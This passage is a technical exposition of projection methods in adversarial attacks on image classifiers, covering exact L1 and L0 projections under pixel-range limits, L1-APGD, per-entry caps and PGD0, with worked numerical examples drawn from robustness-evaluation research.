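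The formula has an earlier source in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which states that the projection onto a budget combined with the pixel range has a closed form for L0, L1 and L2. Croce and Hein learned of this work after their own paper had been accepted, and note that it gives neither an algorithm for the L1 case nor an analysis of how much computation it takes.

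### Why the order of operations matters

Under an L1 budget, projecting onto the budget and clipping to the pixel range can miss the nearest point that satisfies both constraints, whichever step comes first. This doesn't happen under an L-infinity budget. For example, suppose two pixels have values x = (0.9, 0.5), the proposed change is u = (0.8, 0.4), and the budget is ε = 0.4. The pixel range allows the first pixel to rise by only 0.1 and the second by 0.5.

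| Procedure | Result | Budget used | Squared distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the L1 budget, then clip | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Clip, then project onto the L1 budget | (0.05, 0.35) | 0.4 | 0.565 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.50 |

If we project first, the threshold is 0.4, which gives the entire budget to the first pixel and none to the second. Clipping then cuts the first pixel's change from 0.4 to 0.1. The remaining 0.3 of the budget is unused because the projection has already set the second pixel's change to zero.

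Clipping first turns the proposal into (0.1, 0.4), which is 0.1 over budget, so the projection then subtracts 0.05 from each pixel. The result uses the whole budget but divides it badly. The first pixel should stay at its limit of 0.1 because its original proposal, 0.8, was far above it, but clipping first removes the difference between a proposal of 0.8 and one of 0.1. The exact formula subtracts its threshold, here 0.1, from the original proposal, which gives 0.7 for the first pixel and 0.3 for the second. It then clips the 0.7 to 0.1.

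All three results lie in the allowed set, so checking the constraints would not reveal the error. Two earlier L1 versions of PGD, SLIDE by Tramèr and Boneh (2019) and an attack by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), projected first and then clipped. Croce and Hein prove that, for any proposal, the result of this order never has a larger L1 size than the exact projection, and under mild conditions it has a strictly smaller one.

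The proof depends on whether the exact projection uses the full budget. If it does, the shortcut of projecting and then clipping uses less whenever the clip removes anything, because clipping only moves entries towards zero and so lowers the L1 size by the amount it cuts off. If the exact projection uses less than the full budget, its threshold is zero and it only clips u. The shortcut subtracts a threshold from each entry before clipping, so none of its entries can be larger in magnitude than the exact projection's.

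Croce and Hein conclude that the shortcut keeps the attack from exploring part of the allowed set. No point is strictly unreachable, because the shortcut leaves any perturbation that is already allowed unchanged, but a step that leaves the set can end up far inside it after projection. In a simulation with random images and steps of L1 length ε, steps that changed fewer than about 50 entries ended on the boundary of the budget with the exact projection and far inside it with the shortcut. SLIDE changes 31 entries per step on CIFAR-10, so it falls in the range where this bias is strong. An attack that keeps ending up inside the budget leaves part of it unused, and the strongest perturbations probably lie on the boundary.

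On two CIFAR-10 models, replacing the shortcut with the exact projection improved almost every attack that Croce and Hein tried. Their own attack improved a lot, but the two older ones improved only slightly, so the shortcut explains only part of why earlier L1 attacks were weak.

The projection also matters in Square Attack, a black-box method that searches without gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps a change if it helps. The original version puts each candidate on the boundary of the budget and then clips it to the pixel range, which worked poorly for L1. Croce and Hein instead triple the size of the candidate perturbation and project it exactly. The projection removes the excess by soft thresholding, making the perturbation sparser and the attack more effective.

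### Dykstra's algorithm for other intersections

The clipped soft threshold relies on the simple form of the L1 budget and the pixel range. For general closed convex sets, Dykstra's algorithm finds the nearest point of an intersection using only the projections onto the separate sets. Alternating between those projections leads to some point in the intersection, but usually not the nearest one. To correct this, Dykstra's algorithm stores what each projection removed and adds it back before the next projection onto the same set.

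In the two-pixel example, the first round projects onto the L1 budget and clips, which gives (0.1, 0) as before. Before the next L1 projection, the algorithm adds back the (0.4, 0.4) that the first projection removed. Before the next clip, it adds back the 0.3 that the first clip removed from the first entry. The second round gives (0.1, 0.15), the third (0.1, 0.225) and the fourth about (0.1, 0.26). The distance to the exact answer, (0.1, 0.3), halves each round.

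Each round of Dykstra's algorithm includes a complete L1 projection, so the direct formula is much faster here. The algorithm is useful when no such formula exists, for example when an attack combines several convex constraints. Its guarantee does not extend to the L0 set, which is nonconvex.

### Which entries a step should change

The projection repairs a step, but the attack must first decide which entries to move. If the step s may have L1 length at most α, then

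g · s ≤ max |gᵢ| · Σ |sᵢ| ≤ α · max |gᵢ|.

Equality holds when the whole step goes to the entry with the largest gradient, so the steepest L1 step changes one entry. An attack with 100 such steps could change at most 100 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image, and each step would require its own gradient computation.

The pixel range changes this result. Suppose an attack starts from the clean image and maximises g · δ over all perturbations that respect both limits. The attack does best by changing the entries in order of gradient size, largest first, and moving each one as far as its pixel value allows until the budget runs out. If the three entries with the largest gradients have room for changes of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, an attack with a budget of 1 changes them by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so only the third stops short of its limit.

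For an image with uniformly random pixel values, the average room per entry is one half, so the best step should change about 2ε entries. Croce and Hein calculate an average of 24.67 for ε = 12. This partly justifies changing several entries at once, as SLIDE does, but changing even 25 entries per step would make slow progress within the usual number of iterations. SLIDE selects the 1% of entries with the largest gradients and moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.

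The best percentage of entries for SLIDE to change per step depends on the model. Croce and Hein tested five settings between 0.1% and 10% on twelve CIFAR-10 models. The default of 1% was best on eight models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A poor choice can make a model look far more robust than it is. One classifier trained against L-infinity perturbations had a robust accuracy of 14.2% with the 1% setting and 59.4% with the 10% setting.

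### How L1-APGD adapts its steps and its radius

Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, uses the same form of step as SLIDE but adjusts how many entries each step changes as it runs. The first steps have L1 length ε and change a fifth of all entries, which is 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts the nonzero entries in the best perturbation found so far and divides that count by 1.5 to get the number of entries the next steps change.

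The same check sets the step length. If the number of entries has fallen by more than 5% since the last check, the search is still moving towards sparser perturbations, so the step length returns to ε and the attack restarts from its best point. Otherwise, the step length shrinks by a factor of 1.5, though never below ε/10. The attack begins with broad changes and later refines a small group of entries. The final number of entries was on the order of 2ε on average, with differences between models, although the algorithm doesn't enforce this.

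L1-APGD also starts with a larger budget than its final perturbation may use. Croce and Hein expect the highest losses on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where most entries are either unchanged or at an end of the pixel range. A search confined to the set may need many steps to reach such a face. These points also lie inside any larger L1 ball, where the search can move toward them more freely. The attack therefore spends 30% of its iterations with a radius of 3ε, 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε. At each change of radius, it projects the current result exactly onto the smaller set. Only perturbations from the final phase count.

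On the two models for which Croce and Hein plotted the attacks' progress, even the single-radius version did better in 25 steps than the two older L1 attacks did in 100.

### Robust accuracy at ε = 12 in 2021

Croce and Hein compared L1 attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows five of their twelve models. SLIDE and L1-APGD each ran once for 100 iterations. The last column shows L1-AutoAttack, an ensemble of Square Attack, a minimum-norm attack, and repeated runs of L1-APGD under two losses.

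| Model | Clean accuracy | SLIDE | L1-APGD | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L1 | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 together | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
| Trained against L2 | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Trained against L-infinity | 88.7% | 14.2% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| Defence with misleading gradients | 79.4% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% |

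L1-APGD found more errors than SLIDE on eleven of the twelve models. The exception is the model in the last row, whose defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This disrupts the gradients, which a better projection cannot correct. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced that model's robust accuracy to 20.2% on its own.

These results are now historical, but they show that published L1 robustness could be greatly overestimated. Xu and Yang had reported a robust accuracy of 59.6% for a model whose accuracy fell to 7.6% under L1-AutoAttack. The comparison with SLIDE does not isolate the effect of the projection, because L1-APGD also changes the choice of entries, the step length and the radius.

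The weakness of earlier attacks also affected adversarial training. Croce and Hein trained a network against ten-step SLIDE at ε = 12. After about 4,000 iterations, the network's robust accuracy against 100-step L1-APGD fell close to zero, though it remained robust to SLIDE. Changing 5% of the entries per step instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but final robust accuracy was only around 50%. Training with ten-step L1-APGD instead produced the first model in the table.

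Croce and Hein suspect that perturbations from standard L1 attacks all change a similar number of entries and that the network therefore learns to resist only that kind, but they have no final explanation. Their own model may have a mild version of the same problem, since five attacks outside L1-AutoAttack together lowered its robust accuracy to 59.7%, slightly below the 60.3% under L1-AutoAttack.

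### Adding a cap on each entry

L1 attacks tend to concentrate their budget on a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks need to do this by also capping the change in each entry at c. The exact projection still uses the formula above, with the room γᵢ replaced by the smaller of γᵢ and c. The researchers find λ by 32 steps of bisection instead of sorting, each halving the interval that contains λ.

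Shirian and colleagues tested L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-L1, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its radius during the search. They ran each attack on six models with ordinary training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for a total of 18 settings. The main L1 budgets were 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet, and the caps ranged from 64/255 down to 2/255. The success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that an attack gets the model to misclassify. For each setting, they selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

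In all 18 settings, the selected cap was 32/255 or less, and the median was 8/255. The attacks kept a median 97% of their uncapped success, but that percentage is less informative than the caps because the selection rule guarantees at least 95% in every setting. Under a 99% rule, the median cap rose to 32/255 and the largest to 64/255.

With the cap, the median largest change in the perturbations fell by 80%, and the effective support nearly tripled. Effective support is ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which equals n when a perturbation changes n entries equally. To check whether the capped attacks looked more spread out only because they used less of the budget, Shirian and colleagues reran L1-APGD without a cap on the same CIFAR-10 images, giving it only as much L1 budget as the capped attack had used. Without the cap, the median largest change was 0.31 and the effective support was 37. With the cap, they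 were 0.06 and 90.

On an ImageNet model, the capped perturbations were also closer to the clean images according to two learned measures of visual similarity. For L1-APGD with a cap of 4/255, the median distance fell by 68% on one measure and 62% on the other. Shirian and colleagues did not test human viewers.

Running an ordinary L1 attack and clipping its result to the cap can be much less effective than enforcing the cap at every step. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255, clipping afterwards gave success rates of 46.7% for L1-APGD and only 3.8% for FMN-L1, while enforcing the cap at every step raised both to about 92%. Clipping at the end leaves part of the budget unused, whereas an attack that applies the cap during the search can move that part to other entries. FMN-L1 is probably affected more because it minimizes the size of the successful perturbation, so almost any reduction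 restores the correct label. This comparison covers only one model and two attacks, so the size of the gap may differ for others.

The uncapped attacks used their original projections, while all capped attacks used the exact projection. For SLIDE in particular, the capped and uncapped versions therefore differ in their projection as well as the cap.

### Why a smaller set can give a higher score

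Real searches sometimes succeed more often under a tighter cap. This wouldn't happen with a perfect search, because any perturbation that respects a cap is also allowed without it. On an ImageNet vision transformer with ordinary training, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.3% with a cap of 4/255.

The uncapped success rate is low because the attack failed to find perturbations that exist. Under the same uncapped budget, SLIDE reached 71.1% and FMN-L1 reached 76.0%, and any perturbation that succeeds under a cap is also in the uncapped set. The attack's success rate at the selected cap of 4/255 is 106% of its uncapped rate, but only 85% of the best rate it reached under any cap.

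Running the attack more times narrows such gaps. Shirian and colleagues ran L1-APGD five times on 700 images with another ImageNet model. After one run, the success rate was 88.7% without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. After five, the rates were 92.4% and 94.4%, so the gap halved from 4 to 2 points. An evaluator interested only in the L1 budget can include some capped runs among the restarts, since any adversarial examples they find are also within that budget.

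### Mixed results on adversarially trained models

The cap that an attack can tolerate varies much more among adversarially trained models. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained model, L1-APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255, while SLIDE needed 64/255. On a model trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 together, both attacks needed 64/255.

The biggest exceptions were two transformers trained against L-infinity perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On both, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This is plausible because such training teaches a model to resist small changes spread over the whole image, so an L1 attack may have to rely on large ones. SLIDE kept its success on the ImageNet transformer even with a cap of 4/255, but it succeeded on only 6.0% of images without one, compared with 20.8% for L1-APGD.

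### Guiding where the budget goes

With both an L1 budget and a cap, an attack has to spread its changes over many entries, and the question is which ones. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, give the search a hint by adding a term to the loss,

λ′ · Σ (Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ| / (total budget),

where λ′ sets the strength of the hint. Mᵢ measures how strongly the correct class's score depends on pixel i in the clean image, scaled to average 1. The term rewards changes to pixels of above-average importance and penalises changes elsewhere, without altering the allowed set. (The actual term uses a smooth version of the absolute value.)

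Subtracting 1 is essential because the term otherwise rewards larger changes everywhere. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attack without any hint had a success rate of 10.2%. Adding the term without the subtraction lowered this to 3.9%, while the full term raised it to 19.6%. A map with the importance values shuffled at random still gave 14.2%, so part of the gain comes simply from distributing the budget unevenly.

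The main experiments covered ten adversarially trained models. The budget allowed an average change of 4/255 per entry, and the caps varied around 12/255, so an attack could use the whole budget by pushing about a third of the entries to their caps. The guided attack beat the strongest of three matched attacks on every model, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. But those three attacks spread their changes almost evenly, with only about 11% of the total in the most important 10% of pixels. L1-APGD, adapted to the same limits, beat the guided attack on all three models where Shirian and Vadaei compared them.

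| Model trained for | Guided attack | Adapted L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.0% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet | 36.0% | 69.0% |

The hint thus helps attacks that distribute an L1 budget poorly, but a search designed for L1 is still stronger.

The guided attack clips to the caps and the pixel range before it projects onto the L1 budget. The lemma of Croce and Hein does not cover this order. Shirian and Vadaei replaced this sequence with the exact projection and found that the success rate fell by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and rose by 0.4 on ImageNet. The order probably mattered so little because the steps are small. Each step moves an entry by at most about 2/255, so clipping can discard no more than that from an entry before the L1 projection. SLIDE, with the settings that Croce and Hein used, moves each selected entry by about 0.1, or 25/255, so it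 can overshoot the pixel range by much more.

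## Projection when the number of changed pixels is limited: the L0 budget

The set of perturbations allowed under an L0 budget is not convex, but projecting onto it exactly takes no more computation than the L1 projection. Because the set is not convex, the nearest allowed point may not be unique, and a tiny change in the proposed perturbation can move the projected point a long way.

### A union of coordinate subspaces

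If we ignore the pixel range for now and count entries rather than pixels, a perturbation meets the L0 budget when all its nonzero entries lie within some set J of k positions. For each J, the perturbations that are zero outside J form a coordinate subspace, a flat set like a line or a plane through the origin. The L0 set is the union of these subspaces. With two entries and k = 1, it consists of the two axes of the plane. There are about 10⁴⁸ ways to choose 24 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and each gives its own subspace.

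The union of these subspaces is not convex, even though each subspace is. For example, the perturbations (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) each change one entry, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), changes two. Any perturbation with d entries is the average of d one-entry perturbations, each containing one of its entries multiplied by d. If pixel values are not restricted to a range, the only convex set that contains the whole L0 set is therefore the entire space.

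The pixel range makes the comparison with L1 more precise. Let γᵢ again be the room that entry i has in the direction of its change. The smallest convex set that contains every allowed perturbation then consists of those within the pixel range that satisfy

Σ |δᵢ| / γᵢ ≤ k.

This is an L1 budget in which each entry counts as the fraction of its room that it uses. It allows k entries to move all the way or 2k entries to move halfway, but only the first meets the L0 budget.

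### Hard thresholding

Projecting a proposed perturbation u onto a single subspace keeps the entries in J and sets the others to zero. The squared distance from u is then the sum of the squares of the discarded entries. This sum is smallest when J contains the k entries with the largest absolute values.

Bauschke, Luke and colleagues (2012), in *Restricted normal cones and sparsity optimization with affine constraints*, use an exchange argument to prove that the projection keeps the entries of u that are largest in absolute value. If J is the set of entries kept, replacing an entry uⱼ in J with an entry uᵢ outside it changes the squared distance to u by uⱼ² − uᵢ². This change is negative when |uᵢ| > |uⱼ|, so the best set cannot leave out an entry that is larger in absolute value than one it keeps.

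The projection onto the L0 set is therefore hard thresholding. For u = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and k = 2, it gives (0.5, −0.3, 0). Soft thresholding with an L1 budget of 0.4 kept the same two entries but shrank them to 0.3 and −0.1. Sorting the entries by magnitude shows which ones to keep, without a search through 10⁴⁸ subspaces. A selection algorithm is faster because it finds the k-th largest magnitude without ordering the rest, which takes time proportional to d.

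Projection onto some other non-convex sets takes more computation. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Method for Optimization Problems with Structured Geometric Constraints*, Jia, Kanzow and colleagues (2022) compare the L0 set with the set of matrices of limited rank. Projection onto the second set similarly keeps the largest singular values and discards the rest, but it first requires a singular value decomposition, which takes far more work than a sort.

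Optimising over the set can be hard even though projecting onto it takes little computation. Hard thresholding works because squared distance is a sum with one term per entry, so the value of keeping one entry does not depend on which others are kept. A network's loss has no such structure. Bauschke and colleagues point out that even for linear equations with more unknowns than equations, finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

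In a small example, Jia and colleagues minimise a convex quadratic function of five variables, of which at most two may be nonzero. The function would have a single minimum without this L0 limit. With it, each of the ten pairs of variables has its own stationary point, with function values from −2.33 to −41.33. Their method, which relies on projected gradient steps, reached the best point from all 1,000 random starts. When they also required the fourth variable to be zero or negative, which ruled out the four best points, 61 of 1,000 runs ended at a point that was not optimal. Attacks on neural networks involve far more possible sets of pixels and a much less regular function, and gradient steps with this projection often get stuck on a poor set.

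### Ties

If the k-th and (k+1)-th largest absolute values are equal, there are several nearest points. For u = (0.5, 0.5) and k = 1, both (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are at distance 0.5 from u. More generally, if t entries tie for the last r places, keeping any r of them gives a nearest point.

A sign step from the clean image moves every entry with a nonzero gradient by the same α, so hard thresholding can no longer distinguish a large gradient from a small one. Which entries it keeps then depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties. When Croce and Hein adapted PGD to L0 in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, they divided the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries instead of taking its sign. This fixes the L1 length of the step and preserves the proportions between entries.

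Tied scores can also make the result exceed the budget. The formula of Wang and colleagues keeps every entry whose score is at least the k-th largest, so for u = (0.5, 0.5) and k = 1 it keeps both entries. An implementation should select exactly k positions instead of comparing scores with a threshold.

How an algorithm breaks ties can determine which solution it finds. In another example, Jia and colleagues minimise ½(y − 1)² + ½(z − 1)² over nonnegative y and z, at least one of which must be zero. The two best points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their method always found one of them, even when it started at the origin, but which one depended on the projection chosen at points where y = z. The choice is harmless here because both points are equally good, but it can matter in an image, where two tied pixels may affect the classifier differently.

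A tie at the point where PGD stops even proves that a better perturbation exists, provided that the loss is smooth and the step size η is below 1/β, with β the smoothness constant from before. The result comes from Lu (2015), in *Optimization over Sparse Symmetric Sets via a Nonmonotone Projected Gradient Method*. Suppose that δ is one of the nearest points to its own gradient step δ + ηg, so that PGD may stay there, and that δ′ is another. Since the two distances are equal,

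g · (δ′ − δ) = ‖δ′ − δ‖² / (2η).

The linear model thus predicts that the loss rises from δ to δ′. Smoothness limits the error of this prediction to (β/2)‖δ′ − δ‖². When η < 1/β, this bound is smaller than the predicted rise, so the loss is strictly higher at δ′.

### Sudden jumps

Near a tie, the nearest point is unique, but a small change in the proposal can move it much farther. With k = 1, the proposals (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are about 0.014 apart, while their projections, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are about 1.41 apart, or 100 times as far. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 raises the factor to 1,000, and it grows without limit as the entries get closer to a tie. A rounding error in the gradient can therefore change which pixel the attack modifies.

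A step in Jain and Kar's convergence proof also fails, because projection can now move a point farther from a member of the set. For example, the proposal (1, 0.99) is about 1.00 away from (0, 1), which meets the budget, but the proposal's projection, (1, 0), is 1.41 away. Projection can at most double the distance to any member of the set, by the triangle inequality, because the projection is at least as close to the proposal as that member is.

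Hard thresholding is stable under small changes when the k-th largest absolute value exceeds the next one. If every entry changes by less than half the gap between these two values, the same k positions remain the largest, and the projection acts like projection onto a fixed subspace, which never increases the distance between points. With thousands of entries, though, the gap is likely to be small unless the gradient is concentrated on a few of them.

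### Which changes to keep when pixels have limits

The pixel range changes which entries the projection should keep. Consider one entry with proposed change a, and let c be that change after clipping to the pixel range. If the entry may change, its best value is c, and it adds (a − c)² to the squared distance from u. If it must stay at zero, it adds a². Letting it change therefore reduces the squared distance by

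a² − (a − c)² = c(2a − c).

Croce and Hein call this reduction the gain. The total squared distance is the sum of all a² minus the gains of the entries that change, so the exact projection works as follows.

1. Clip every proposed change to the pixel range.
2. Compute the gain of each entry from its proposed and clipped change.
3. Keep the clipped changes with the k largest gains and set all others to zero.

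The following example has three pixels and k = 1.

| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Proposed change a | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Clipped change c | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gain c(2a − c) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Squared distance from u if only this entry changes | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.41 |

Hard thresholding followed by clipping keeps the first entry, because its proposed change is the largest, and then cuts that change to 0.1. Clipping followed by hard thresholding keeps the second, because its clipped change is the largest. Neither order finds the nearest allowed perturbation, (0, 0, 0.4). As with the L1 budget, checking the constraints would not reveal the mistake, because both results satisfy them.

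The gain never falls when the proposed or the clipped change grows, so if one entry has larger proposed and clipped changes than another, it also has the larger gain. The shortcuts can go wrong only when the rankings by proposed change and by clipped change disagree, as they do here.

Hard thresholding before clipping can also waste the whole budget. If a pixel is already at 1 and the gradient pushes it upward, its clipped change and its gain are both zero, but ranking by the proposed change alone may still select it as one of the k. The exact rule selects only entries with positive gains, so the projection changes fewer than k entries when fewer than k have positive gains.

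Wang and colleagues give the same rule but score each entry by the square root of the gain, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They describe it as clipping first and then projecting onto L0. Taken literally, that is the shortcut that wrongly keeps the second entry in the example. Their formula avoids this error because it computes the score from both the clipped and the unclipped proposal.

The principle predates its use in attacks. *Penalty Decomposition Methods for L0-Norm Minimization* (2010) proves it for any function that is a sum of one-variable terms. One finds the best value for each variable separately, computes how much it improves on zero, keeps the values with the largest improvements, and sets the rest to zero. Zero must be an allowed value for every variable, which holds here because the unperturbed image is valid, but the allowed values need not form an interval. One can therefore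 replace clipping with rounding to the nearest valid 8-bit level and still obtain the exact projection onto 8-bit images with at most k changed entries. It is better to round only at the end of an attack, because rounding during the search would erase small steps.

### What the gain measures

The gain also has a meaning in terms of the loss. On the first step from the clean image, the proposed change in an entry is a = η|g|, where g is that entry's gradient. Dividing the gain by 2η gives

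|g|c − c² / (2η).

An entry's gain is the rise in loss that the linear model predicts for its clipped change, minus the distance penalty used to derive the PGD update. The k entries with the largest gains therefore contribute most to the objective that the update maximizes.

The step size η in an L0 attack affects which pixels change as well as how far they move. If η is so small that no entry reaches its limit, the gain is η²g², and the ranking depends only on the size of the gradient. If η is very large, every entry with a nonzero gradient moves to its limit, and the ranking approaches the ranking by |g|γ, the size of the gradient times the available room. A pixel at 0.98 with a strong upward gradient can therefore rank first with small steps and near the bottom with large ones.

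### Colour pixels

When the budget counts pixels, Croce and Hein clip all three channels and add up their gains:

gain of pixel i = Σ cᵢⱼ(2aᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ), summed over its channels j.

They then keep the k pixels with the largest sums. Suppose one pixel has a proposed change of (0.6, 0, 0), another has (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), and neither needs clipping. Their total gains are 0.36 and 0.48, so the projection keeps the second pixel if the budget is one pixel. If the budget is one channel value, it keeps the 0.6 change in the first pixel instead, because each channel of the second has a gain of only 0.16.

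Adding gains works because each channel value belongs to only one pixel. If the budget counts groups that share pixels, such as overlapping patches, each group's gain depends on which others are chosen, and the projection can be hard to compute.

### A cap on each change

A pure L0 attack can turn a blue pixel in a clear sky yellow. To make such changes less conspicuous, an attacker can add an L-infinity budget, which caps the change to each entry at ε. The projection stays the same, except that it clips every proposed change to the cap as well as to the pixel range.

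The cap can change which entries the projection keeps. In the example with three pixels, a cap of 0.1 clips every change to 0.1. The gains become 0.19, 0.09 and 0.15, so the projection now keeps the first entry instead of the third. When all entries can move equally far, the one with the largest proposed change has the largest gain.

A single cap does not suit all parts of an image. Croce and Hein note that it has to be very small to hide changes in regions of uniform colour, where almost any variation stands out. In one of their photographs, the changes were clearly visible both after an attack with only an L0 budget, which changed 0.04% of the pixels, and after an attack with a cap, which changed 2.7%.

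### Limits that follow the image

Croce and Hein therefore let the limit vary with local contrast. For every channel of every pixel, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its two immediate neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically, and set σᵢⱼ to the square root of the smaller value. The standard deviations lie between 0 and 1, so the square root raises small values proportionally more. This gives the attack more freedom but still allows no change where the variation is zero.

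In a colour image, a changed pixel must have the form

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ,

where κ sets the overall strength. For their experiments on CIFAR-10 they chose κ = 0.4. Each pixel has only one free number, λᵢ, which makes it brighter or darker while roughly preserving its colour. A pixel in a uniform region has σᵢⱼ = 0 and cannot change at all. The same is true along a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, because the colour does not vary in the direction of the edge.

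The allowed changes to a pixel now form a line segment in three-dimensional colour space. Write v for the vector with entries σᵢⱼxᵢⱼ and a for the proposed change to the pixel. The nearest point on the whole line has

λ′ = (v · a) / ‖v‖².

Clipping λ′ to the values permitted by κ and the pixel range gives the nearest point on the segment. Each pixel's gain is ‖a‖² − ‖a − λv‖², where λ is the clipped value of λ′, and the projection again keeps the k pixels with the largest gains.

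For example, a pixel with colour (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and σ = 0.5 in each channel has v = (0.25, 0.20, 0.10). If the proposed change is (0.3, −0.1, 0.1), then λ′ is about 0.58, which is clipped to the limit κ = 0.4. The resulting change is (0.10, 0.08, 0.04), with a gain of 0.034. The proposal lowered the green channel, but the projection raises it because the three channels can only rise or fall together. Most of the proposed change is lost, since its squared length is 0.11 and its squared distance from the projected change is 0.076.

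For greyscale images, Croce and Hein allow additive changes of up to κσᵢ in either direction, so each pixel's allowed values form an ordinary interval and the rule for single entries applies directly.

In Croce and Hein's example photograph, the attack with these limits and the attack with a uniform cap both changed 2.7% of the pixels, but they consider the changes made under these limits imperceptible. The example images support this, though κ and the formula for σ are design choices, not measured thresholds of human vision.

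### Why symmetry simplifies the choice

For some sets, the order of the entries is enough to find the projection without computing gains. In *On the Minimization Over Sparse Symmetric Sets*, Beck and Hallak (2015) studied projections when the L0 budget is combined with an additional limit that is symmetric, meaning that reordering the entries of an allowed perturbation gives another allowed perturbation. If the limit also allows any entry to change sign, as L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets do, the projection selects the k entries of u with the largest absolute values, then projects those entries onto the additional limit.

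An exchange argument shows why this works. Suppose |u₁| is larger than |u₂|, and a candidate changes the second entry by w, with the sign of u₂, but leaves the first at zero. Because the constraint is symmetric, the attacker can move this change to the first entry and give it the sign of u₁. The squared distance from u then falls by 2w(|u₁| − |u₂|), so the original candidate was not the nearest point.

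For u = (0.6, −0.5, 0.3), with k = 2 and an L2 budget of 0.5, the first step keeps 0.6 and −0.5, which have a combined L2 norm of about 0.78. Rescaling them to meet the budget gives roughly (0.38, −0.32, 0). The gain rule doesn't apply here because an L2 budget limits the entries jointly, so the best value for each depends on the others.

Lu also covers symmetric sets whose members are all nonnegative. For these sets, the first step sorts the entries by their signed values, because a large negative proposed value can only become zero.

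The pixel range around an image is generally not symmetric under reordering the entries of a change or reversing their signs. If two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the change (0.1, 0.5) is valid, but swapping its entries would push the first pixel to 1.4. If every pixel is 0.8, each change must lie between −0.8 and 0.2, so reordering the entries keeps a change valid but reversing their signs may not. For the proposal (0.7, −0.6) with k = 1, the first entry is larger in absolute value, but that pixel can rise by only 0.2. Keeping the first entry reduces the squared distance to the proposal by 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the second, so the exact projection keeps the second.

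Mousavi, Kimiaei and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in general terms in *An efficient penalty decomposition algorithm for minimization over sparse symmetric sets*. They classify a box with equal limits for all entries as symmetric under reordering, but neither nonnegative nor symmetric under sign changes. Among uniform images, the exceptions are mid-grey, where every change can range from −0.5 to 0.5, and black, where every change must be nonnegative.

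For ordinary images, the gain rule handles the pixel range because the limits apply to each pixel separately. The rule for symmetric sets handles an L2 or L1 budget because such a budget applies to all entries in the same way. An attack that combined an L0 budget, an L2 budget and the pixel range could not rely on either rule, because the L2 budget couples the entries and the pixel range sets different limits for each entry.

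## Why gradient steps with exact L0 projection get stuck

The exact L0 projection takes little computation, so the obvious sparse attack is PGD with that projection. Croce and Hein built this attack and named it PGD₀. Each iteration divides the gradient g by its L1 norm, adds η times the result to the perturbation, and projects onto the valid perturbations that change at most k pixels. They evaluated it with 20 iterations and 10 random restarts. For one value of k, the attack took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.6 seconds for their black-box search.

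Zhong and Liu think PGD₀ is very likely to get trapped in local maxima because the budget is nonconvex. A two-pixel example shows how this happens.

### How the support freezes

Let k = 1, and suppose the attack has changed the first of two pixels by 0.5, so δ = (0.5, 0). The gradient there is (0, 1), so the loss would rise if the second pixel rose. A step of 0.3 gives (0.5, 0.3). The projection keeps the larger entry and returns (0.5, 0), the starting point. The next iteration computes the same gradient and returns to the same point, so repeating steps of this size makes no progress. A step of 0.6 gives (0.5, 0.6), which the projection turns into (0, 0.6), discarding the first pixel's change.

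That jump is risky. A zero gradient on the first pixel means that small changes to it have no effect, perhaps because 0.5 is its best value. The loss could still fall a lot when the pixel returns to its original value.

On an L1 ball of radius 0.5, the step of 0.3 instead leads to (0.35, 0.15). Soft thresholding subtracts 0.15 from each entry, so the second pixel keeps half of the step, and the next step adds to it. If the gradient stays the same, the following points are (0.2, 0.3), (0.05, 0.45) and (0, 0.5). These four steps move the whole budget from the first pixel to the second, and the attack could converge to any mixture in between. The L0 set with k = 1 contains no points where both pixels are changed, so the attack must either jump from one pixel to the other or go back through the clean image.

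The same thing happens with more pixels. Leave the pixel range aside, count single entries, and let m be the smallest absolute change among the k changed entries. The perturbation can stay where it is, under gradient steps of size η, exactly when

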